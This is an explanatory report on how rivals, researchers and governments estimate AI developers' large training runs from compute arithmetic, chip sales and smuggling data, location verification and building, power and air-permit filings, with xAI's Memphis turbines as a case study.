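# Detecting a rival AI developer's large training runs through compute disclosure and physical signals

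## Large training runs and who can observe them

A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve an AI model by processing data on many chips at once. The largest runs, at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, for weeks or months. The companies usually keep the size and dates of these runs secret. Competitors, governments and independent researchers try to estimate them from the chips a company buys, the buildings and electricity it needs, and the figures it publishes.

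### How a run works

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and the chips adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make the prediction slightly better. No single chip could hold a large model or process the data in a reasonable time, so engineers divide both across a cluster. The chips have to exchange results before the next step can begin, and one slow chip delays the rest, so developers want them in one building or in a few sites with very fast links between them. Pretraining therefore requires a great many chips close together, drawing power in sync for a long time. Clusters have grown quickly. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), clusters of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, while xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 by the time the paper appeared.

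Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs from it. Answering customers' requests is also inference. The chips that generate attempts do not have to work in step and can be in different buildings.

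To outside observers, pretraining looks fairly distinctive, but reinforcement learning can look, for much of its duration, like a company serving its users. A developer can also put one pretrained model through several rounds of reinforcement learning and release more than one product from the results, so the number of models on sale is a poor guide to the number of runs.

### Training compute

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate: how many of these operations a chip performs each second. The two are related as follows:

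training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the chips' average speed over the run as a fraction of their peak speed. It falls well short of 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because hardware fails. Outsiders seldom know it, so they usually have to assume a value.

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the Nvidia H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, bases this unit on peak 8-bit speed (8-bit means that each number is stored in eight binary digits). One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the H100's own peak 8-bit speed. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them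 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The convention is simple, but it leaves out memory and the network between chips, both of which affect how much training a cluster can do. Numerical precision also matters, because an H100's peak speed at 16 bits is half its 8-bit speed. Anyone who applies the 8-bit figure to a 16-bit run has to halve the utilization, or the estimate will be twice as large as it should be.

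A developer with 20,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% utilization would take about 97 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would take 19 or 20 days. The chip count alone therefore doesn't determine the size or length of a run. Errors also multiply. If the true utilization could be anything from 20% to 50%, the estimate of training compute is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, before counting uncertainty in the other terms. The chip count is often itself an estimate, based on how many megawatts the site can draw.

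10²⁶ FLOP is a natural benchmark because it is the compute threshold above which SB 53, California's frontier AI law, imposes legal duties on developers, though it now looks rather high. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that Anthropic had recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵. The 20,000 H100-equivalents above would complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about ten days.

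In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN noted that Anthropic's figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That seems right, but it only partly answers the worry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents is a little over 0.1% of that, too small to find by counting chips worldwide.

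### Why a rival wants to know

AI companies have been interested in each other's training runs for as long as they have competed. In 2026, leading developers began to talk about slowing down together, which gave them a second reason to be interested.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

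In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the "key step" for making any commitment verifiable and immediately committed Anthropic to that step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly endorsed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture.

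Sacks's challenge is a fair test of sincerity, but it doesn't address the difficulty the signatories had described. A company that slows down loses ground immediately and gains safety only if others slow down too. If it can't tell whether they have, it has to guess. It may trust a cheating rival and fall behind, or wrongly suspect an honest one and return to full speed, which gives that rival a reason to do the same. Good evidence therefore has to show when rivals are complying as well as when they are cheating. Such evidence also matters among firms that have no agreement. If outsiders overestimate the size of a competitor's runs, as McCandlish says they generally did with Anthropic's, fear of being overtaken can push them to build faster than the facts warrant.

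Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows. A pact between US firms to slow down would therefore depend partly on what they can learn about Chinese training runs, which invited evaluators are unlikely to be able to observe soon.

By the end of November, Anthropic had announced a specific delay that others could try to check. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily, said the company would put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because, he said, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after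 training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

### How large, when and for what purpose

Checking these commitments and proposals requires different kinds of evidence. An observer would need to know how large a run is to check a compute threshold, and when pretraining starts to check Anthropic's delay. The 14-day wait, like some of the more ambitious schemes from outside the industry, depends on what people inside the company do with a finished model. For example, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, among other options, that the law require a company to use perhaps 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on safety work that it publishes.

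Size is the easiest feature of a training run for outsiders to bound. A company cannot perform more operations than its chips allow, and chips, buildings and power lines are hard to hide. This gives outsiders an upper limit, but the actual run may be far smaller because companies divide their chips among customers, experiments and several runs at once.

The dates of a run are harder to establish. An observer who could place its start only within a given quarter could not tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise of a six-week delay. Power use might not reveal the delay either, because the site could draw about as much power as before while its chips served customers, ran experiments or continued reinforcement learning for existing models.

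Purpose is the hardest thing to establish from a distance, because the same chips can do any of this work. The 14-day wait may leave no physical trace.

Some proposed limits use measures other than compute. Kaplan reports that Pachocki suggested "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Chip counts and power readings could support or cast doubt on a company's account of its progress, but the loss is recorded only in the developer's systems.

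### Who can see what

Outside observers can gather some evidence without anyone's consent. Satellite companies can photograph building sites, and analysts can estimate chip purchases from financial reports. Chip sellers, power utilities, permitting agencies, and cloud providers that rent machines to the developer hold other evidence, which they acquired through business or regulation. Some of these records are public by law, and others are confidential under contract. The developer's own statements can be by far the most precise evidence, since it knows its chip utilization and the dates of its runs, but it also has the strongest motive to slant them.

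Four kinds of observer can draw on this material. One is a rival firm, which can buy satellite images and read public filings like anyone else, and whose engineers know better than most people what a plausible run looks like. It may also share suppliers with the competitor or hire people away from it. But its view is limited. According to IT之家, Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, and McCandlish could say only that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Firms cannot safely exchange the numbers either. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

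Research institutes work from public material and publish their findings. Epoch AI bases its chip estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports. It acknowledges that some estimates are weak and is least confident about Trainium, Amazon's own chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes another dataset, which estimates how much compute each leading developer uses rather than owns. The distinction matters because developers rent much of their compute. Coverage of individual clusters is thinner, with the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* including only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The paper also notes that a cluster's location does not show who is using it, since many clusters are open to remote customers.

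Unlike either of these, governments can demand answers under penalty. They can also use customs records and intelligence, but their legal power stops at the border. By the same paper's count, the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of known AI supercomputers in 2025 and China held 15%. The US government could in principle compel reports on most of the clusters that the paper lists, but for the Chinese ones it would have to rely on negotiation or remote observation.

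An auditor with access to the developer's internal systems can best tell what a training run is for, because it can read job logs and interview staff. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that auditors check published reports of how a company divides its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, partly so that they can monitor such figures.

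An auditor needs the developer's invitation and cannot pass on everything it learns. When the nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. That may be enough for the public, but a competitor deciding whether to hold back its own next run would have to take METR's word for much of it, and its engineers would probably most want to see the redacted material.

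## Chip purchases and deliveries

A developer with no auditor inside a rival company can start by counting the rival's chips. Chips pass through the accounts of several firms before they are used for training, and some of those firms have to report to investors or customs officers.

### From the factory to the data center

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most advanced AI chips to order. Nvidia, whose designs provide most of the world's AI compute, usually ships its chips to a server builder such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro. The builder puts them into servers and delivers the servers to a cloud company or an AI developer, which installs them once a building has power. TSMC has records of how many chips it made, Nvidia of how many it shipped to each builder, the builder of where it sent the servers, and the buyer of which hall they are in. Most of these records stay confidential.

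Nvidia publicly reports its revenue from AI chips and servers to investors every quarter, and its annual filing gives the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners database makes little use of those shares, because these customers are mostly server builders. Nvidia's remarks to investors are more helpful. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half of its data center revenue to five hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. That share is an estimate, because Nvidia infers the final buyers from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

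A chip supplier's disclosures can reveal a developer's purchases. Broadcom, which oversees production of Google's TPU chips, told investors that Anthropic had placed $21 billion of orders for the TPUv7 in late 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Competitors therefore learned roughly how much compute Anthropic was adding before most of it had arrived.

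Customs records track chips by country rather than by company. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses these records to estimate the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

Market analysts can sometimes predict chip supply further ahead by tracking suppliers. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. A year later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, including those from 2024, which fits the forecast well.

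### From revenue to fleets

Few companies publish chip counts, so Epoch AI's chip sales database estimates them from revenue. According to the database's *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. For Google's chips, it starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, of which custom processors made up about 65%, and most of that money came from Google. Epoch AI divides Google's part by prices estimated from manufacturing costs and an assumed profit margin, such as about $12,000 for a TPUv7.

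A disclosure by Nvidia allows one good check on the method. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, which is respectable for a count made from accounts and press reports, though a rival would care most about the newer chips.

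Dividing the total among buyers adds more uncertainty. For 2025, Epoch AI assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Most of these shares began as analysts' estimates for 2024, which Epoch AI adjusted to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the buyers' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% because Meta's overall investment was growing so fast that an unchanged share would have implied Meta was spending a smaller fraction of it on Nvidia. Epoch AI then runs a simulation that draws random values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times, and reports the median with a 90% interval.

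The width of the interval depends mostly on what the buyer discloses. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Dividing the megawatts it added that year by the chips it added gives 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI used such ratios, adjusted for newer chip models, to convert the company's later power figures into chip counts, and the resulting interval is a few percent wide. Epoch AI extrapolated Meta's share of AMD's AI chips in 2025 from one firm's estimate, and that interval runs from 30% to 60%.

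The ownership figures below run to the end of 2025. The figures for CoreWeave and xAI, and the comparison between xAI and the four largest hyperscalers, come from the owners methodology. Epoch AI calculated the five hyperscalers' joint share separately, and Google's share comes from Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The last row, from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, measures use rather than ownership.

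| Company or group | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024 | End of 2025 |
| Google | About 25% of compute sold since 2022, some three-quarters of it TPUs | Through 2025 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, each | Four to seven times xAI's total, counting Nvidia chips alone | End of 2025 |
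| CoreWeave | 852,000 H100-equivalents (811,000–866,000) | End of 2025 |
| xAI | About 550,000 H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | Used 20–30% of the world's AI compute | During 2025 |

These numbers go out of date quickly. The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave and xAI together owned nine months earlier.

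Estimates of when chips are deployed are less certain than estimates of how many were sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database assumes a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI shortened the lag to about five weeks by the end of 2025, reasoning that no company would leave billions of dollars of chips in storage. Nvidia books its revenue when the server builder takes delivery, so the time spent assembling and shipping servers adds to the delay. Nvidia's financial quarters also end a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI has to interpolate.

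The assumed lag between a chip's sale and its use matters a great deal when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, because the latest quarter's sales then make up about a fifth of all the compute ever sold. If those chips are not yet installed, an observer who counts them as running will overstate the working stock by about a quarter.

### Chips sold against chips located

An observer with chip sales figures can subtract the number of chips at known data centers from the total sold. The remainder is the most that a secret cluster could contain.

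Epoch AI finds sites largely through satellite images, permits and company statements. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both the total compute sold and the chips at each site are estimates.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports a corrected data error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which implies a stock of roughly 20 million. That count covers chips from 2025 or earlier, so the stock in December 2026 was larger. Even at 20 million, the 54% remainder is almost 11 million H100-equivalents, and the most favorable end of the interval is over 4 million. The cluster in the earlier 97-day example had 20,000, so the corrected error alone equals fifty such clusters.

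A hidden cluster of that size would be one of many data centers missing from Epoch AI's coverage. Epoch AI mainly covers sites that began operating in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI, it estimates about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power (the power drawn by the computing equipment itself). At that ratio, 20,000 H100-equivalents need about 23 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would hold about 86,000 and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks at 30% utilization. Another gap is ordinary Amazon data centers, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

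The remainder is large enough to include a cluster of a million H100-equivalents, but one that size would be harder to hide because it would need more than a gigawatt, and Epoch AI expects people to notice and report sites that big. A developer also cannot hide more chips than were sold, so comparing sales with known sites is more informative for a single buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about 250,000 were at Abilene by September. An observer would have to account for the other half, some of which presumably served Oracle's other customers, such as ByteDance.

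Comparing the chips sold to a company with the chips located in its data centers is partly circular for some companies. Epoch AI derives xAI's holdings from the capacity of xAI's known data centers, so the two figures necessarily agree, and neither would include a secret xAI site. Epoch AI says it leaves out such dependent figures when it uses ownership data to analyze a site. To rule out a hidden cluster, a rival would need evidence of xAI's purchases that does not come from its data centers.

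### Chips that never reach the market

Among the large American companies, Amazon's chip count is the hardest to estimate. Amazon designs Trainium itself and rents the chips out rather than selling them, so there is no Trainium sales revenue to divide by a price. Until Amazon disclosed its total in February 2026, Epoch AI inferred it largely from two data center campuses built for Anthropic and guesses about how much of Anthropic's and Amazon's capacity they represented. Its estimate of 2.5 million chips was about 1.8 times the figure Amazon then disclosed. Google also designs its own chips and did not sell them until 2026, but it buys them through Broadcom, whose accounts help outsiders estimate the number.

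Amazon's disclosure shows that even a fairly successful search can leave many chips unlocated. Epoch AI places about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the two campuses at the end of 2025. The other 400,000 equal roughly 270,000 H100s in computing power, enough for thirteen clusters of 20,000 H100-equivalents each.

### When the owner is not the user

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all their compute, and the database credits rented chips to the cloud company. Purchase counts are therefore most informative about companies such as xAI and Google that train on their own hardware. For companies that rent, cloud providers can supply better evidence of who uses which chips. Spending figures help a little too. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers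 customers' requests and experiments as well as training.

Financing arrangements can also obscure which developer uses the chips. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, and Meta's Hyperion campus will have a similar arrangement. At Abilene, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or share ownership of the site and Oracle reportedly buys the computing equipment, while OpenAI, which uses it, has no known stake. Someone searching for chips under OpenAI's name would miss one of its largest sites. Companies usually make these arrangements to raise capital rather than to keep secrets, but the chips are just as hard to trace to them.

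The buyer on Nvidia's books may also resell the chips after delivery, lawfully or not, and no filing has to record where they go.

### What smuggling shows about delivery records

Smuggling gives a rough measure of how often delivery records show the wrong location, because investigators have traced some of the chips. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though it notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China. Prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought.

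Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, is a less certain case. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers holding about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. In both cases, people who could see the delivery records ran the same check, comparing a buyer's deliveries with the space it had or the machines on its floor.

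Public allegations of chip smuggling total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To allow for undetected cases, Epoch AI made one estimate from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and another from the number and volume of sellers inside China. It combined the two into a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, based partly on a loose analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the 660,000 figure is sensitive to this share.

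Customs data provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by recording errors.

Smuggling makes delivery records much less reliable for some developers than for others. The median estimate of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's compute, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips it credits to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI stayed with them, since most known smuggling ran through server builders and smaller Asian clouds. Smuggling therefore hardly affects an American rival's estimate of Microsoft's compute, but it greatly affects estimates for Chinese developers, because smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's total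 at the median and more than half at the top of the interval. Prosecutors and reporters exposed these shipments months or years after they happened, by which time a training run could have finished.

Nvidia has changed its position on chip smuggling. On a trip to Taiwan, Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senators doubt that Nvidia knew as little as it claims, but a company that delivers its chips to server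 builders does lose direct sight of them early in the supply chain.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would replace the delivery address with periodic evidence of where the chip is. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts the methods into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based. In an asset-reported system, the chip or its software reports its position. Topology-based methods infer the position from the chip's place in the network. Owners can try to falsify either kind of evidence.

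Delay-based methods are harder to fool. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in under 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The chip must also sign its reply with a key that no other machine has, or a computer in Singapore could answer for it. Developers have demonstrated the approach on Nvidia H100s, according to a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

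Congress is close to requiring something similar. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025)). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year and gave the Commerce Department a choice of mechanisms. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) also reports that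 Nvidia will require AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

Much would depend on the mechanism Commerce chose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March text lists "periodic" on-site audits as one option. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand or bring in borrowed ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and timed replies at unpredictable hours would largely address it.

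The act would help only slightly in monitoring a rival's training runs. It covers chips shipped abroad, so it would not apply to a cluster in Texas, and its reports would go to the US government rather than to competitors. A chip correctly reported to be in Malaysia may also be running work for a customer in Beijing. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

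### From a fleet to a run

When a company owns its chips and its suppliers publish accounts, purchase records can show the size of its fleet to within about 25%. That is precise enough to rule out some training runs. For example, with 550,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilization, xAI would have needed almost a year to complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, so it could not have secretly finished one in the spring.

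The same fleet could have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for twenty-five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Purchase records cannot show how many of these runs xAI did, if any, or when a run began. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the one-quarter lag, and its suppliers would presumably go on delivering chips under existing contracts whether or not the company kept its word.

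## Permits, grid connection requests and environmental filings

Chips used for training need a building with power and cooling. In the United States, the builder first has to deal with a utility and several state and local agencies, and outsiders can read much of the information they collect. They collect it to deal with smog, water, property taxes and blackouts, and don't need to know what the chips will compute. Their files can therefore show how big a site will be, but not whether anyone trains models there.

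### What a builder files

Practice varies by state and county, but a large data center usually produces these records:

| Document | Who files it, and where | Figures | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | The buyer, often an affiliate, with the county | Location, acreage, date, sometimes price | Usually |
| Tax abatement | The developer or landlord, with a city, county or state | Promised investment and jobs, length of the tax break | Usually, once officials vote |
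| Building permit or registration | The owner or contractor, with a city, county or state | Floor area, cost, planned start and finish | Often online |
| Air-quality permit | Whoever operates the generators or turbines, with a state or county air agency | Number and size of engines, emissions | Usually, sometimes only at an office |
| Water permit | Whoever runs the wells or treatment plant, with a state or county | Gallons per day | Usually |
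| Interconnection request | The future customer, with a utility or grid operator | Megawatts, date wanted | Often only as regional totals |

Land and tax records mostly help an analyst find a site and its owner. Building records are more useful for dating construction. In Texas, owners register construction projects with the state, which puts each entry online. One entry, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Abilene Campus Core Building* (2025), lists a single-story building of 126,425 square feet that will cost $180 million. The owner registered it in December 2025 and planned to build from April 2026 to June 2027. The form has no field for megawatts, though, and buildings with the same floor area can hold very different amounts of computing.

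Water figures are a weak guide to a data center's size because cooling systems vary widely in water use and sites share supplies. A 2025 notice from TDEC, Tennessee's environment department, describes an applicant's proposal to recycle up to 13 million gallons of wastewater a day for xAI's Colossus data center, a power plant and a steel mill combined. Attributing all of that water to Colossus would badly overestimate its size.

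### Reading an air permit

The air permit is usually the best single document for estimating a data center's power. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and diesel exhaust pollutes, so the operator normally needs a permit even if the generators hardly ever run. According to TDEC's *Data Centers*, the state regulates the engines and turbines rather than the data center. The permit therefore covers the equipment an analyst wants to know about.

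If a permit lists 60 backup generators of 3 megawatts each, they could together supply 180 megawatts. Operators often size their backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so this is an approximate ceiling on facility power. Dividing it by peak PUE, the facility's maximum power over its maximum IT power, gives the IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, which gives about 150 or 129 megawatts. By Epoch AI's latest estimates, Stargate Abilene has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,240 per megawatt. At that ratio, the permitted site could hold between about 159,000 and 185,000 H100-equivalents.

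The generator count is somewhat reliable because regulators check it. In 2025, DAQ, a state air-quality division, reviewed a site with at least 59 generators. It asked the applicant to correct the generators' positions, then to supply missing emissions data for generator 59, because it needed these details to model how the exhaust would spread. Applicants also have a reason not to understate the count, since they could not legally run the generators they left out.

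The ceiling can still be too high or too low. A permit covers what the operator plans, which may include spare generators or buildings it never finishes. Some operators install backup for only part of their load, which Epoch AI says is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can resume from a saved copy after an outage, while paying customers notice an interruption immediately. Total generator capacity at such a site could be far below peak power, so the analyst needs a second source, such as a count of cooling towers or a utility's figures.

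Gas turbines may be a site's backup or its main power supply. If they are the main supply, their capacity has to be added to whatever the grid provides. The permitted running hours are a better guide to their role than the operator's description.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis

xAI's two data centers in Memphis show how much these documents can reveal, and how far they can lag behind the site. On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. NPR (2024) reported that the chamber would not say where, citing "global security concerns", and that some city council members had heard of the project only the night before or that day. The location did not stay secret for long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reproduces a map dated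 July 9, 2024, on which the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), had marked an existing 8-megawatt substation at the site and a future one of 150 megawatts.

That first site, Colossus 1, is a former Electrolux factory. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the utility planned to raise the old substation's capacity to 50 megawatts, and xAI wanted 150 in total. Supplying that much would require a new substation and approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates the power. By May 2025, xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one (MLGW, 2025). It had asked for another 150, which the utility hoped to supply by December if TVA agreed.

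A rival with only these figures would have estimated the site's power at 150 megawatts. But Colossus had about 200,000 chips by then, which would need roughly 290 megawatts at CoreWeave's ratio of 1,472 watts per chip. Gas turbines parked outside the building could supply the difference.

Neighbors noticed xAI's turbines in Memphis before permit records revealed them. According to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents of the project, the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits on August 1, 2024, and the department found none. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines around the clock. The Federation of American Scientists dates xAI's permission for 15 turbines to 2024, but the county's answer and the application date contradict that.

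In spring 2025 SELC hired a plane and counted 35 turbines. Its timeline dates the images to April 9, but the federation dates one photograph from a flight for SELC to March 31, so SELC probably published the count on April 9. The mayor then said that only 15 were running. SELC flew again with a thermal camera, and the images, dated April 24 in its timeline, showed more than 30 in operation. The application had listed fewer than half of the turbines on the site.

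County officials and SELC disagreed about whether xAI had broken the law. The federal Clean Air Act requires permits for stationary sources of pollution, while mobile engines are covered by standards that their manufacturers must meet. County officials said that an exemption let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. In a 2024 letter, SELC had argued that xAI's four 16-megawatt turbines needed permits even if they were temporary. One of its lawyers later told reporters that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had run out anyway (Fortune, 2025).

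On June 17, 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organization that SELC represents, gave notice that it would sue xAI. SELC says xAI then removed every unpermitted turbine, and xAI told WREG, a Memphis television station, that it had decommissioned all the temporary ones. The county approved the 15 permanent turbines on July 2. SELC appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot, which left the argument about temporary turbines undecided in Memphis.

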